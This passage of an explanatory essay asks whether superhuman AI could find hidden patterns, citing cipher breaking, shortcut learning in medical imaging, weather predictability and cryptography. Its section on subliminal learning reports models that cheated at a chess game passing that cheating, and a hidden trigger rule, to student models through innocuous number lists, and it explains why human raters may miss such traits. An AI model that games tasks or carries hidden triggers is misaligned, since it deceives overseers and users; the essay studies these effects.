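The 26 years since publication overstate how hard people tried to solve the puzzle. According to Valsorda, practitioners had no serious concerns about the curves, so few experts had much reason to work on it, and the bounty was only about $12,000. The answer has some practical value because it rules out the most detailed theory of how the NSA could have planted a weakness. That theory required about 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, and the clock leaves barely 30, or about a trillion times fewer choices. The procedure also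 produces eleven valid seeds that NIST never published, and nobody knows why NIST skipped them.

### Old ciphers

In the autumn of 2026, people with access to the newest models solved dozens of historical ciphers. The best-known is an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, about two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Carter Church, an engineer, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of it from a 1969 French Army journal. The model transcribed the signs and broke the code, which are usually jobs for different specialists, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026).

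The "217 years" in that headline makes the feat sound greater than it was. Without digital tools, the job could have taken weeks, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). Church says historians know how to break such ciphers but "have more important problems to solve". The letter was in an online archive, and nobody was working on it. He thinks AI mostly adds persistence.

The model's work on Enigma, the cipher machine that German forces used in the Second World War, is more impressive. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account from the website Crypto Cellar Research, which publishes messages that its experts haven't been able to break. A user asked Astra only to try to break any of them. The model picked the message that looked most promising and suspected that it was related to another whose text was known. From this it guessed that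 a place name, Rosenow, occurred twice in a row. It then wrote its own Enigma simulator and a program that searched for settings consistent with the guess.

Such a guess, called a crib, is useful partly because an Enigma machine never turns a letter into itself. If any letter of the crib lines up with the same letter in the coded message, the crib can't be at that position. For the 14 letters of "Rosenowrosenow", this rules out about 42% of the possible positions before the search starts. Astra's method was an old one that Polish and British codebreakers had also used. Frode Weierud, who runs the website, commented that Claude Opus 5 had helped break a second message days later, also with a crib.

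For many ciphers, a rule from the mathematician Claude Shannon estimates how much text is needed to confirm that a solution is right. A simple cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys, or 88 bits. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, while a letter of ordinary English carries about one, so each letter of readable text provides about 3.7 bits of evidence against wrong keys. After roughly $88 / 3.7 \approx 24$ letters, normally only one key gives a sensible message. The second Enigma message had 63 letters, and an Enigma key is somewhat shorter than 88 bits, so a decryption that reads as fluent German is almost certainly correct.

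This check fails if the solver is free to invent the rule as well as the key, because a flexible enough rule can turn a short cipher into almost any sentence. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. The cipher has only two lines of numbers. A reader soon linked to a refutation, and others on Schneier on Security (2026) argued about whether the proposed rule produces the claimed text from the printed seventeenth-century book.

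Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told the AFP news agency that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. He expects some of the rest to stay unsolved for years because there is too little related material. For example, if a text is shorter than Shannon's limit, several keys will produce sensible messages, and even a more intelligent solver can't tell which is right without outside information.

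The same AFP report describes a pattern that human senses cannot detect. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD burned hundreds of papyrus scrolls in Herculaneum, and most would fall apart if unrolled. Researchers X-ray the scrolls and use AI to find the writing inside. In June 2026 they announced the first complete virtual unrolling of one, a treatise on ethics. Once the ink is visible, scholars can read it like any other Greek text.

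### How far these cases support the claim

For each pattern, the table gives the most likely reason it stayed hidden, how strong the human competition was, and whether people can follow the pattern now.

| Finding | Why people missed it | Human competition | Can people follow it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex in retinal photographs | Many weak cues | Ophthalmologists without practice | Partly |
| Race in X-rays | Probably many weak cues | Radiologists' general experience | Mostly not |
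| Neuroscience results | Weak cues, too much to read | Experts working alone | Mostly not |
| Chess concepts | Too much calculation | Top grandmasters | Yes, for those selected |
| Murmurations | Nobody thought to look | Decades of expert work | Yes, but the cause is unclear |
| NIST seeds | Nobody had the right idea | Amateurs and a small bounty | Yes |
| Old ciphers | Too much work, little interest | From near neglect to serious hobbyists | Yes |

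Each finding came from a narrow system or a general model that falls well short of ASI. This supports the claim about superintelligence, because a far more capable system should be able to find at least as much. The cases also show that data people already had contained undiscovered patterns, sometimes in tables that experts had been using for decades.

The results that people can follow (a wave on a graph, a date in August 1997 and a letter in French) are all short, and anyone can check them. But the medical images and neuroscience abstracts seem to involve thousands of small cues, and people can confirm that the predictions work without learning much about why. If an ASI's discoveries were mostly of this second kind, people would have to accept its predictions based on their track record.

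A list of successes may not support a general conclusion, because nobody has published a comparable list of searches in which AI found nothing, and patterns that people can't understand or check are less likely to appear in a journal.

People also chose the question in nearly all of these cases. They supplied the labels for sex and race, offered the bounty and kept the lists of unsolved ciphers. Astra picked which Enigma message to attack, but someone had first sent it to a page of unbroken messages. Murmurations came closest to a pattern that nobody was looking for, and a student saw them in a graph.

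## Telling real patterns from false ones

A system that chose its own questions would examine far more possible patterns than people ever have, and most of them would be false. People relying on it would need ways to tell which were real, even when they couldn't see the patterns themselves.

### More searching finds more false patterns

Suppose a researcher has 100,000 measurements for each patient, none of them related to a certain disease. She keeps every measurement whose apparent link with the disease would arise by chance only 1% of the time. About 1,000 pass this test. If she tests those again on new patients, about 10 pass a second time, and a third test would probably remove them all.

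Now add 20 measurements that really are linked to the disease, each with an 80% chance of passing any one test.

| Tests passed | Meaningless measurements left | Real ones left | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% |
| One | 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Two | 10 | 13 | 56% |
| Three | 0.1 | 10 | 99% |

Repeating the test works, but every round needs a new group of patients and loses a fifth of the real links.

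A stronger pattern-finder would also try combinations of measurements. There are about 5 billion pairs, so 50 million meaningless pairs would pass the first test and 500,000 the second. The usual remedy is a stricter standard. To keep the chance of even one false pair below 5%, the researcher must require a result that luck would produce only once in 100 billion tries, which is about 6.8 standard errors from chance. A cue that is right 52% of the time typically stands two standard errors above chance after 2,500 cases, and 6.8 after about 29,000. So searching 5 billion pairs takes only about 12 times as much data as testing a single idea.

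The remedy requires knowing how many patterns the system tried, which an automated search can hide. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) warns that AI systems that do research autonomously can quickly generate many candidate results and keep the most favorable. If they see their scores on the test data along the way, they may choose results just because they score well on that data. For example, if 1,000 useless models each guess the answers to the same 2,500 yes-or-no questions, the best of them will typically score about 53%, which looks better than the genuine 52% cue.

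A model can fit its training data perfectly without finding a real pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced the labels on a standard set of photographs with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". The networks learned the random labels perfectly, with no change to their training settings, but did no better than guessing on new photographs. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts, the same networks also fit the true labels almost perfectly, and then did well on new photographs, so nobody could have distinguished the two cases by their training scores.

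### Regularities that have to appear

*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) proves that any large enough database contains regularities, whatever its subject. Calude and Longo were replying to Chris Anderson, who wrote in 2008, as editor of Wired, that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves" and that science could do without theories.

Their simplest example is a string of 0s and 1s. In 01100110, no three equal digits are evenly spaced. Adding a ninth digit always creates such a trio, since a 0 completes one at positions 1, 5 and 9, and a 1 completes one at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 strings of nine digits contain such a trio. A theorem by the Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden extends this to any number of evenly spaced equal digits, provided the string is long enough. Ramsey's theorem guarantees similar patterns in relationships.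 For example, any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers.

These theorems also hold for data from coin tosses, so a regularity of this kind can't be evidence of a law behind the data. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They conclude that nearly all correlations are spurious, because nearly all long strings are incompressible and so count as random.

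The proof is sound, but it implies less about real data than that conclusion suggests. One reason is that the guaranteed regularities are tiny. A binary string needs 1,132 digits before it must contain six equal digits at equal distances. Describing their starting position and spacing takes about 18 bits and saves at most six. Such a regularity isn't a pattern if a pattern has to shorten the description of the data or improve predictions.

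Second, the conclusion depends on treating all possible databases as equally likely. Calude and Longo say that a good compression program shortens files by about 13.6% on average, and calculate that a random string of 2,048 digits would have less than one chance in $10^{82}$ of shrinking that much. Real files often shrink that much, so they are unlike typical random strings. We therefore can't learn what share of the correlations in medical or weather records is spurious by counting possible strings, and have to examine the records themselves.

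Calude and Longo object to treating correlations as a replacement for theory and experiment, but they don't reject data mining. They note that tenth-century Chinese doctors observed that a mild smallpox infection protected people from a severe one, long before anyone could explain why.

### Shortcuts

Some false patterns survive testing on new data because the new data has the same flaw as the training data. In shortcut learning, a network gets the right answers by relying on a feature that merely accompanies what it is supposed to detect.

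*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known case, a network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

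About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861. Networks can easily do this because they can recognize the hospital. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

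The network's score of 0.931 owed a lot to the mixture of hospitals. Recognizing the hospital doesn't help when every X-ray comes from the same one, and the network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was higher than both, so the drop from 0.931 doesn't mean it had become worse at reading lungs.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation with training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

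| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network that performed best on data from the hospitals where it was trained performed worst on data from elsewhere. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are rough, but the gap in the bottom row is far too large to be due to chance.

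The problem persists in cancer research, where networks are often trained to read genetic mutations from microscope images of tumors because this would save an expensive laboratory test. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined such networks across several cancers. The study used samples from more than 8,000 patients, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Mutations in the gene BRAF, for instance, often occur together with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. A network can learn to look for the instability and report the mutation. Its accuracy then drops among patients who all have the instability, because the instability no longer helps it tell which of them have the mutation.

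For some of the predictions, the networks were right just over 80% of the time, while tumor grade, which pathologists already record, gave about 75%. The hidden pattern added about five percentage points. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies, concludes that the images do contain molecular information that AI can extract, but it is hard to tell how much of a network's score comes from that information.

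People can see a metal token once they know to look for it. But networks can also detect sex and race in medical images, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that these can act as unintended predictors of disease. People may not be able to see this kind of shortcut.

### Real patterns that people can't see

It would be convenient if patterns that people can't see were usually false, but an experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, shows that they can be real. It uses adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered so slightly that people notice nothing, although a classifier (a network that sorts images into categories) changes its answer. The experiment works like this:

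1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and pick another category at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier calls the picture a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the picture "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. Train a new classifier on many such pictures, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

Almost every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new classifier correctly labeled 63.3% of the ordinary photographs. Random guessing among the ten categories would get 10% right, and a classifier trained normally got 95.3%.

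In a stricter version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule. For example, every picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". A classifier that learned from visible shapes would then call ordinary dogs cats. The classifier trained on these labels still got 43.7% of ordinary images right, so it must have relied mostly on something other than visible shapes.

Ilyas and colleagues define that something else precisely. A feature $f$ turns an image $x$ into a number, and the correct answer $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the answer, so that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if this remains true after the most damaging small change $\delta$ that an opponent can make,

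$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

The new classifiers had learned features that were useful but not robust. Ordinary classifiers use them too, because training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, whether it is a cat's ears or a faint texture.

Later work has limited what the experiment proves. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that some adversarial examples exploit the blind spots of one particular network and don't use features that are invisible to people but predictive. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a harder test of whether a network can learn generally useful representations of images from the invisible features alone. Neither point changes the main result, that features people couldn't see predicted the correct labels of new photographs. But those photographs came from the same collection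 as the originals, so some of the features could be shortcuts, like the hospital's metal token.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A hidden pattern can also depend on who is reading the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues explain the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on about 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student then says "cat" much more often than it did before training.

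This probably happens because the instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, though a person reading the lists sees no sign of it. If the student started from the same weights as the teacher, training it to imitate those numbers also pushes it toward the teacher's other tendencies.

The trait can also be a skill or a tendency to cheat. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters accurately, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. In another test, a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game produced lists of numbers. Students trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

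The effect is fragile, however, and it can fail in several ways:

- **A different student.** Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba.
- **Altered data.** Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).
- **A different prompt.** Nief and colleagues trained a student to like wolves with Qwen's standard opening instructions in place. It mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with those instructions and 13% without them.
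- **A different training method.** They found the effect only with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small add-on to the model. It vanished when they trained all the weights.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute two of these conditions. They found the effect in a small model after training all its weights, and also between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though it was much weaker between these. Among students whose preference exceeded that of every control student, the median gain was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and under one point when they differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data. So a shared origin seems very helpful but not strictly necessary.

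Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, keeping each number as common as it had been in the teacher's replies. In one family of models, this preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect. In those cases, anyone could have found much of the hidden pattern by counting how often each number appeared, although nobody would have guessed that the pattern meant "cat".

### Ways to check a pattern

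People can test a pattern without being able to see it, but each method has a different blind spot.

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Patterns that arose by luck | Shortcuts that are also in the held-out data |
| Data from new places | Shortcuts that exist in only some places | Shortcuts that exist everywhere |
| Controlled experiments | Links that aren't cause and effect | Effects that are too slow, rare or dangerous to test |
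| Formal proof | Any error of logic, in every possible case | A precise statement that isn't what people meant |
| Looking inside the model | Sometimes the shortcut itself | Features that have no meaning for people |

Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to detect chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs, because doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube. The network would pass tests on records from any hospital but miss an emergency room patient who has a collapsed lung and no tube yet.

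Experiments are useful because they change one thing at a time. Calude and Longo cite a survey of 56,000 students in which those who drank more had lower grades. Alcohol might harm grades, or students might drink because their grades are bad. Surveying 56,000 more students would presumably confirm the link but wouldn't show which explanation is right. If researchers persuaded a random half of a group to drink less and that half's grades rose, that would be good evidence that alcohol had been harming them. In the experiments on X-rays and subliminal learning, the researchers likewise controlled the training data, so they could compare networks that differed in only one respect.

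Formal proof is the most reliable check where it applies. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small trusted program verifies every step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof (Subramanian, 2026, in *Lean*). The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", which exists because no mathematician can personally check every result. Lean can also verify software. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI converted a widely used compression program into Lean, that the new version passed the program's tests, and that the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input. But a formal proof can't establish that a shadow on an X-ray means pneumonia, because that depends on facts about patients.

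The most direct check would be to look inside the model for the reasons behind its answers. Heat maps helped Zech and colleagues spot the metal token, but they are much less useful for routinely detecting errors. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether a score based on such maps helps to pick out a network's mistakes when added to two simpler warning signs. For diseases that one network had flagged, adding the score changed the AUC for spotting mistakes from 0.646 to 0.648 on NIH X-rays not used to fit the method, and from 0.669 to 0.646 on one of two outside collections.

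Ilyas and colleagues suggest a deeper reason for such results. If a network relies on features that mean nothing to people, an explanation of it can be accurate or understandable, but not both. They think networks should be trained from the start to rely on features people can recognize. The networks they trained this way were harder to fool, but this method may lose some useful information.

### Why human approval isn't enough

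False patterns are a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers train many models partly by having people rate their answers and adjusting the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. But raters see only the answer, not how the model reached it. If one network bases its answer on the lungs in an X-ray and another on which hospital took it, and both correctly answer "pneumonia", they get the same rating, so the ratings can't favor the network that used the right evidence.

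Testing a model on data from the same sources it was trained on can even reward false patterns. A developer who chose between Zech's networks by their scores at the two original hospitals would have picked the one that scored 0.899 over the one that scored 0.739, but the higher-scoring network did worse in Indiana. Asking a model to explain its answer helps only if the explanation is accurate, and a rater who can't see the model's real reasons can't judge that. Reading the training data isn't reliable either, because a reviewer would have approved the lists of numbers that taught a model to cheat at chess.

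A common reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can rerun the procedure that produced the seeds of the NIST curves, although nobody found it for 26 years. Lean can verify a proof that no human could have come up with. Once a machine has identified even a weak cue, confirming it takes about a twelfth of the data needed to pick it out from 5 billion pairs. People can therefore supervise a system that is much better than they are at finding patterns, as long as they can test its results.

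The reply is right about such results, but many important ones don't come in that form. Researchers could check the networks that identified a patient's sex from the retina because the patient's records listed it. If a system predicts that a drug will cause heart attacks in ten years, nobody knows yet whether it is right. A doctor who judges the prediction by whether it sounds plausible will tend to reject the patterns that people have missed.

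It is also hard to check that something is absent. Dubiński and colleagues used lists of numbers to pass on a hidden rule from a teacher model to a student model, which was to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training and for none with male names, so a tester who tried only male names would have found nothing wrong. If a harmful rule applied to one prompt in a million, 1,000 random tests would have a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt, and a tester would need about three million for a 95% chance. A formal proof could cover every prompt, but someone would first have to define harmful behavior precisely enough for a computer to check.

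## What no intelligence could predict

Even a system that never mistook a false pattern for a real one could not predict some things. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every object, and wrote that for it "nothing would be uncertain". *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) examines how close a real machine could get to this. The paper assumes a machine limited only by the laws of physics, with unlimited thinking power, memory and data storage. This is far more than any definition of ASI requires, so any limit on that machine also applies to every weaker one.

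Four limits matter most for prediction, and different things would move each of them.

| Limit | Would more intelligence help? | Would more data help? | Would more computing power help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Somewhat, by improving the model | Yes, but with steeply falling returns | Somewhat, for the same reasons |
| Missing information and noise | Only by working out what to measure | Yes for missing information, no for noise | No |
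| Patterns that take too long to compute | Only if there is a shortcut | Hardly | Not by any achievable amount |
| People who react to predictions | Partly | Partly | Partly |

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose an error starts at $e_0$, doubles every $t_2$ days, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches $e_{\max}$. The forecast is then useful for

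$$T = t_2 \log_2 \frac{e_{\max}}{e_0}$$

days. If a forecaster knows today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, errors double daily, and an error of 5 degrees is too large to be useful, the forecast lasts about 5.6 days. Measuring 1,000 times better adds $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ doublings, or ten more days. To gain another ten, the forecaster would have to measure a million times better than at the start.

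Heninger and Johnson suspect that this is why weather forecasts have improved at a steady pace even though forecasters have used exponentially more computing power. Measurements can't improve forever because quantum mechanics rules out perfect precision. An uncertainty the width of an atom grows to a meter in about 33 doublings.

Chaos still leaves some things predictable. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day in 2030, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find statistical patterns of this kind that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

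### How far ahead anyone could forecast the weather

The formula above sets no absolute limit on how far ahead one can predict, because better measurements always extend the forecast a little. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that the atmosphere does have such a limit, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones.

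A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose errors at one scale take five days to spoil the forecast at the scale of large weather systems. In the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the scale cuts the time an error needs to spread to the next scale up to about 63% of what it was. The total warning time from measuring ever smaller features is then

$$5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + \dots = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

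The first ten terms, which cover features down to roughly a thousandth of the original size, add up to 13.4 days. Measuring everything smaller with perfect accuracy would add about three hours. The five days are only an illustration, but if errors behave this way, no improvement in measurement helps beyond a certain date.

The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report that found errors doubling every five days in an early computer model. They also note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out some important atmospheric processes, as he later acknowledged. In more recent simulations, the limit for exact forecasts is around 15 to 20 days, depending on the region. Ensembles, which average out some random errors, can keep some skill for about 23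 days. Heninger and Johnson's statement that weather simulations become useless after about ten days is therefore too pessimistic.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model from Google DeepMind. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and did the following for each:

1. They ran a forecast from the standard reconstruction of the weather at that time.
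2. They compared the forecast with what the weather actually did over the following days.
3. They calculated how small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the errors, and made those changes.
4. They repeated this many times, gradually extending the period that the forecast had to match.

After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had squared errors 86% lower than the originals, and the smallest reduction for any forecast was 77%. In 61 cases, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and matched the weather over 32 days. These forecasts met a common standard for practical usefulness until day 27.5 and still had detectable skill on day 33. The changes to the starting conditions were about as large as the usual errors in such reconstructions.

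Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the next month's weather to find the right starting conditions. When Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to every starting point, which a forecaster could do in advance, errors fell by only 1% to 2%.

It is also unclear how much of the result reflects the atmosphere and how much reflects GraphCast. In a chaotic model, tiny changes at the start have large effects later, so an optimizer given the actual outcome may find changes that make the forecast match it without correcting any real error about the weather. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the same adjusted starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. This reduced its errors after four days by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The adjustments therefore seem to partly correct real errors and partly compensate for GraphCast's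 own faults.

GraphCast's grid points were about 110 kilometers apart at the equator, too coarse to represent the small features in Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared the forecasts with the real weather, which does contain small features. If those features quickly scrambled the large ones, GraphCast should not have been able to match a month of weather from any starting point. They suggest that small errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly. The experiment is good evidence against treating two weeks as a proven limit on forecasting large weather patterns. It doesn't show that a superintelligence could make a useful 30-day forecast, which would require finding the right starting conditions without hindsight.

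### Missing information and noise

Some prediction errors are unavoidable even when nothing is chaotic. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the predictor knows nothing else about each toss. The best strategy is to predict heads every time, which is wrong 30% of the time. Predicting heads for a random 70% of tosses and tails for the rest is worse, because it is right only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of the time.

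This lowest achievable error is known as irreducible error. If $x$ is everything a predictor knows about a case and $p(x)$ is the true chance of "yes" given $x$, then no predictor can be wrong less often than

$$E^{*} = \text{average of } \min\big(p(x),\, 1-p(x)\big)$$

Seeing more tosses of the coin improves predictions only at first. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who knows that the chance of heads is 70% scores $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ on average. Someone who estimates that chance from 100 earlier tosses scores 0.2121 on average, and someone who estimates it from 10,000 scores 0.21002. A superintelligence would therefore gain almost nothing over a person who had kept a long record of the tosses.

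A different kind of data can lower the floor on error, however. Suppose someone picks at random between a red coin that lands heads 90% of the time and a blue one that lands heads 10% of the time. If nobody records the color, the chance of heads is 50%, and every predictor is wrong half of the time. If someone records it, the error can drop to 10%, because the other 40 percentage points came from not knowing the color. Filming the coin with a fast camera as it leaves the hand might reduce even the remaining 10%. By contrast, as far as physicists know, no measurement reveals when a particular radioactive atom will decay.

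No general method can prove that data contains no further pattern, so in practice it is hard to tell whether the best current predictor's errors come from noise, a missing measurement, or a pattern that nobody has found. An AI recognized patients' sex from retinal photographs, which showed that errors ophthalmologists would have thought irreducible could be reduced.

### Patterns that take too long to compute

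If a stream of random-looking digits is generated from a 40-bit starting number, a computer can find that number by trying every possibility. A secure random-number generator uses a secret starting number of, for example, 256 bits. Its output still has an extremely strong pattern, and the first few hundred bits contain all the information needed to predict the rest. But there are about $10^{77}$ possible starting numbers, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need about $4 \times 10^{51}$ years to try them all.

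The generator behind the NIST curve seeds was much easier to crack, because it was not designed for security and its starting number was just the time on a clock. For a secure one, cryptographers require that no fast program can distinguish its output from true randomness. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* gives the standard definition, which in slightly simplified form is

$$\Big|\Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr[D(r) = 1]\Big| \le \epsilon(n)$$

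Here $s$ is a random starting number of $n$ bits, $G(s)$ is the generator's output, and $r$ is a truly random string of the same length as that output. $D$ is any test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and $\epsilon(n)$ is an advantage that shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $n$. A program that could guess the next digit noticeably more than half the time would be such a test, so the definition also rules out prediction.

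Nobody has proved that such generators exist. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) explains that they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The existence of one-way functions is also unproven. It would imply that P is not equal to NP, which roughly means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. If one-way functions don't exist, a sufficiently clever superintelligence might predict every generator that people now consider secure.

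### Whether the 2026 results weaken the conjectures

In late October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a famous related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two computer scientists proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with $n$ yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The solver has to determine whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes about $2^n$ steps, and the hypothesis was that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with $n$.

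*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic's paper, presents a faster method, along with a proof in Lean. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the running time is

$$2^{O\left(n \,\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The improvement grows very slowly with the number of variables. If we ignore the constant hidden by the $O$ and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent for a million variables is still about 97% of $n$. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables. The observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms. Writing the search for a generator's starting number as a 3-SAT problem would probably take thousands or millions of variables, so the new method wouldn't help.

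The new method is still far too slow to refute the existence of one-way functions or show that P equals NP. Brunner and colleagues also show that an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible and preserves many of the results that relied on the refuted one, with slightly smaller exponents. They list fallback hypotheses in case this one fails too.

The cryptographic result came a month later, on November 30, when Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that exploits extra algebraic structure in some lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some new encryption standards, meant to resist quantum computers, rely on problems about lattices and use ones with this structure to save space. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, gives the algorithm's running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$,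 where $n$ is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. For large $n$, this is far less than exponential.

For the sizes in use, though, the attack is infeasible. The main standards fix $n$ at 256. Taking the constant in the exponent to be 1 would suggest that the attack needs only $256^8 = 2^{64}$ steps, but CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few for the smallest versions. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises organizations that already use these standards to do nothing for now.

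In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) agrees that there is no imminent danger but points out that researchers often improve such constants. In an earlier post, *Every call* (2026), he wrote that it would be astonishing luck if every current cryptographic protocol survived superhuman AI mathematicians "without a scratch".

However, CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack, even for quantum computers, on lattices that lack the extra structure, and that some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. Widely used random-number generators also rely on ciphers and scrambling functions unrelated to lattices. The 2026 results are therefore a good reason to be less confident in particular systems, especially those with a neat structure that an attacker might exploit, but only a weak reason to doubt that secure generators exist at all.

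### Limits from physics and logic

Genewein and colleagues write that ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and list six kinds of limit:

- Physics limits how fast information can travel, how fast a computer can run, how much information fits in a given space, and how little energy it takes to erase a bit.
- Experiments happen in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately enough.
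- Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically impossible.
- Knowledge is incomplete and every measurement has finite precision.
- Some problems take too many steps to solve.
- Some questions have no answer that any computer can find, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

The energy limit makes the secure generator look even safer. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A search that erased one bit for each of the $10^{77}$ starting numbers would use about as much energy as three trillion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes. A computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid this energy use, but it would still need the time to search.

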